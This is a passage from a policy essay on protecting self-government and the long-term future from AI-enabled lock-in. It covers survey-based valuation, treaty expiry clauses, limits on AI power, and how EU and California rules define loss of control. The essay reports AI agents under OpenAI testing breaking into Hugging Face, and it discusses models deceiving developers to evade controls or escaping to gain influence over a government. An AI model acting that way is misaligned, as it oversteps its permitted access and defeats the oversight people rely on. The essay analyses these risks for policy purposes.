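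Governments could ask people what they would pay to protect the long-term future. Shulman and Thornley support a proposal by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein to count "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount that citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. In one precedent, when the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect the long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it.

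Analysts could apply the same approach to self-government without knowing exactly how much people value it in dollars. A programme that cost $3.3 billion a year would cost each of 330 million Americans $10. If it lowered the yearly chance of a lasting dictatorship by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worthwhile for anyone who would give up at least $10,000 to avoid living under one. That is about a 700th of the $7 million that the government would pay to prevent a death, so the programme could be worthwhile even to people who think dictatorship is much less bad than dying. The 0.1-point estimate would again be a guess, though.

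Survey answers are a poor basis for a budget. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. People might be just as insensitive to the difference between thirty years of tyranny and permanent tyranny.

Adding up what people would pay can also give the wrong answer about democracy. Suppose 60 of every 100 citizens would pay $100 each to keep competitive elections, while the other 40 support the ruling party and would pay $200 each to end them. The totals are $6,000 for elections and $8,000 against, so by this method elections should be abolished. Rich people can also offer more than poor people, and future citizens can't offer anything.

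### Self-government as a constitutional right

Constitutions deal with this problem by removing some questions from ordinary political bargaining. Democracies hold elections without first having to show that they save enough lives, and a court can strike down an unlawful extension of a president's term without weighing its value to his supporters. Shulman and Thornley call a policy democratically unacceptable if a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. But a policy can be acceptable in this sense and still take away the next generation's vote, for example if a popular leader persuades most voters to give up the power to replace him.

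Governments spend heavily on defence without putting a price on each death it prevents. An interviewee in the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* applies similar reasoning to AI, and defines national security as "protecting our society’s ability to govern itself and pursue human flourishing". On this view, a government can justify paying to protect elections and courts for the same reason it pays for an army.

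The comparison with defence is risky because governments have often used national security to justify secrecy and emergency powers. It also gives them no way to work out how much to spend on protection. If the right to self-government were absolute, a government could not restrict it even briefly to stop a disease that would kill everyone. Constitutions are better suited to prohibiting a few acts, such as cancelling elections indefinitely, than to setting the budget for preventing coups. A legislature could observe those prohibitions and use break-even calculations to decide how much to spend on prevention.

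### Duties to future citizens

Officials might also owe something to people who cannot yet vote. Officials hold power for a limited time and then pass it on, much as trustees manage property for others. A president who made his party's rule permanent would be taking power that belonged to later voters as much as to today's.

It is hard to say whom someone would wrong by imposing a lasting dictatorship. Any policy that permanently changes a country's politics also changes which people meet and which children are born. Those who grew up under the dictatorship might never have existed without it, so they could not complain that it had made them worse off. But people can have duties to whoever ends up in a certain position. People planning a school building should make it safe for the pupils of 2040, even though they don't know who those pupils will be.

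Such duties could become as demanding as the longtermist argument if they required today's citizens to protect everyone who might live in the next million years, whatever the sacrifice. A narrower duty would require each generation only to leave the next one at least as able to replace its rulers and change its laws. This would usually be a light burden, since it mainly forbids governments to do certain things. But it gives them little guidance about slow losses that aren't caused by any official, such as people losing influence as AI takes over their work.

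### Four kinds of rule

*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests ways to prevent decisions from becoming permanent too early: reauthorisation clauses in major treaties, wider distribution of power over AGI, and a temporary ban on settling or acquiring territory in space. Shulman and Thornley propose refuges to help people rebuild after a collapse.

| Rule | Protects against | Main cost | How it could fail |
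|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties that lapse unless states renew them | Mistakes by the drafters that later generations cannot correct | Repeated negotiations, and the loss of some good treaties | Renewal becomes routine, or one state uses it to extract concessions |
| Limits on any one group's power over advanced AI | A takeover by a company, faction or country | Slower decisions, and more groups that could misuse the technology | The groups collude, or one of them controls the rest |
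| A temporary ban on permanent claims in space | A first settler who decides who owns everything afterwards | Less investment in space industry | A state with a large lead ignores it |
| Refuges and stores for survivors | A collapse from which nobody recovers | Money, with little benefit to most people alive today | The refuges fail, or their rulers keep power afterwards |

A reauthorisation clause makes a treaty expire unless its members vote to continue it, so a mistake doesn't last just because nobody can assemble the votes to repeal it. The clause's value depends on whether states are more likely to renew good treaties than bad ones. Suppose they vote every ten years. If they renew good treaties 99% of the time and bad ones 90% of the time, a good treaty has a 90% chance of lasting a century and a bad one has a 35% chance. If they renew both 99% of the time, the clause achieves almost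 nothing.

Past clauses have had mixed results. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely in 1995, so no further such vote is due. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and repeatedly renewed the powers, but three lapsed in 2020. Expiry is most useful for rules that give somebody power. It is less suitable for a ban on irreversible acts, because an impatient minority could end the ban by blocking renewal.

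Governments can limit their own power over AI more easily than anyone else's. A law could require military and police AI systems to refuse orders that a court has declared illegal, and put different officials in charge of building, auditing and commanding them. This would cost little, but a ruler who already controlled the courts could bypass it.

Limits on one country's power over others are harder to design, because giving every country its own advanced AI system would also make accidents and misuse more likely. Several governments could share authority over a few closely guarded systems. That would spread power without spreading the technology, but anyone who took over the shared institution would control all of its systems.

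States would give up the least by adopting a ban on space claims before they could settle other star systems. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, but any member can withdraw with a year's notice. A new agreement could allow mining and temporary leases but postpone permanent ownership. Inspectors could probably detect preparations for settling whole galaxies, because these would need enormous amounts of energy. A single small probe would be much harder to detect, and once it was far enough away, nobody could call it back.

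Shulman and Thornley call refuges a "pure longtermist good" because they would save at most a small share of the people alive when disaster struck. Public support might grow if more people thought about the long term. In one survey they cite, 23% of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when people were prompted to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. However, these answers are about extinction, and respondents did not have to pay for refuges.

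A refuge could preserve humanity without preserving human control over the future. If generals or billionaires ran the only refuge, their families might rule the society that its survivors rebuilt. Several countries could each run a refuge, choose occupants partly by lot, and store records of how different societies have governed themselves. Leaders who expected to survive a nuclear war in comfort might also take greater risks, which is a reason not to reserve places for them.

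### What the law calls loss of control

Several recent laws and proposals mention loss of control, but the term refers to control over an AI model rather than humanity's control over its future. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite a California law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The safety chapter of the EU code, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), treats loss of control as the risk that people will no longer be able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this is one of four "specified" risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess, along with "harmful manipulation", cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Developers must also look for other risks to society,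 and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions "potential harms to democratic processes" as an example. A developer could therefore have to consider a loss of self-government even if it caused no deaths.

The chairs who led drafting of the code's safety chapter call the code "a voluntary tool" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A company that doesn't sign it must still meet the binding obligations of the EU's AI Act, but can do so in another way.

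California's law, SB 53, depends much more on deaths and damage. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One way a model could cause such an incident is by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must report several kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state, usually within 15 days, including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

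An AI system that escaped its developer and quietly gained influence over a government would not meet that description unless somebody was hurt. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if its behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and damage. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so if Congress passed a law that allowed a president to entrench himself with AI, SB 53 would not count the result as a catastrophic risk.

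Neither text deals directly with a model that obeys the wrong person. A dictator might have perfect technical control of an AI while nobody else had any control. Legislators could require companies and governments to report attempts to give a model secret loyalties, or to use one to avoid legal limits on power, even if nobody was injured. The rule would need to define these attempts narrowly, because a government could otherwise use it to investigate ordinary political opponents.

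RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments and others have no common framework for analysing or responding to these risks, and do not agree on the best warning signs. Until they share a framework, companies and regulators may disagree about whether a reportable loss of control has occurred.

### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

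In 2026, companies and governments faced the question of how far to go to prevent a loss of control before it became a catastrophe. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies later signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for slower progress, and rival executives including OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him.

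OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks that summer, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September the company paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). These pauses were easy to reverse and needed no new authority. But OpenAI decided when to end them and stood to gain from ending them, while its rivals could keep working.

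On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the one-page accord calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that companies fix any problems. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

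The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

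The accord mainly addresses models that do things their developers don't want. One purpose of the planned controls is to ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways", but a model that helped its owners seize power would be doing what they expected. Each company hires its own auditor, who may be reluctant to lose a client. A law could require auditors to report to the legislature as well as to the company. If they reported only to the president, the accord could give him more influence over the technology without making him more accountable for how he used it.

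The public might accept much more. Townhall cites one September poll in which most respondents favoured an immediate halt to developing superintelligence, and another in which 63% believed the technology could destroy humanity. Shulman and Thornley expected very cautious regulation to burden people, who might miss out on new medicines and other products. The polls suggest that many voters would tolerate this burden, although people can easily support a halt when a pollster doesn't mention its drawbacks.

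Townhall opposes a general slowdown, partly because of competition with China, and proposes that companies use at least 75% of their computing power to serve customers and researchers. It cites one estimate that the current share is less than 40%. The proposal would leave companies less computing power for training AI systems that build their successors, and so would slow the work that worried many supporters of a slower pace. But it could speed up the replacement of workers and officials, and with it the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

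Competition law is another obstacle for companies that want to slow down together, because it restricts agreements between rivals. Townhall notes that the industry has asked for an exemption. A collective slowdown could make everyone safer, but the companies could also use it to raise prices or exclude newcomers. A government could grant a narrow safety exemption that expires after a year unless the legislature renews it. It could also set the limits itself, so that firms would not have to negotiate with each other.

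### What rivals can agree on

Rival governments could agree to prevent extinction more easily than they could settle which values should shape the future. This is a good reason to keep a treaty on pandemics or nuclear weapons separate from any plan for an ideal society, since disputes about the plan could stop states from signing the treaty.

States that disagree about the ideal society can still avoid settling the question too soon. Seven of the twelve countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 had already claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty neither recognised nor rejected these claims. It prohibited new ones and provided that nothing a country did while the treaty was in force would strengthen its case. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed, even though it was during the Cold War. A treaty on space could work similarly, letting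 each state keep its own view of who should eventually own what.

Antarctica was an easier case because nobody expected to dominate the world by owning it. Suppose two rivals each value their own permanent settlement at 1 and the other's at 0.2. Competing to impose a settlement loses each side 0.1, and keeping the question open until they can compromise is worth 0.7 to each. If both have an even chance of winning, competing is worth 0.5 after that loss, so they should agree to wait. If one has a 90% chance, competing is worth 0.82 to that side, and it will refuse. The agreement fails once either side believes its chance is above 75%, even if that belief is wrong. States have the best chance of reaching such an agreement before anyone has a clear lead.

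Agreements to prevent extinction can fail for similar reasons. A country that wants to avoid an AI catastrophe may still refuse to stop development if it doubts that others will stop, and states have to decide who bears the burden of any restriction. IANS reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both measures could reduce the danger without requiring the two governments to share any values, but they don't limit what either country may build.

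Rulers may also have reasons to keep decisions open abroad that they lack at home. A dictator may welcome a treaty that stops foreign rivals from claiming other star systems, because he might lose that race. He has no such reason to accept regular elections, free newspapers or courts that can overrule him. Governments can negotiate over territory and technology, but the limits on each ruler's power will depend mostly on what that country's people can secure for themselves.
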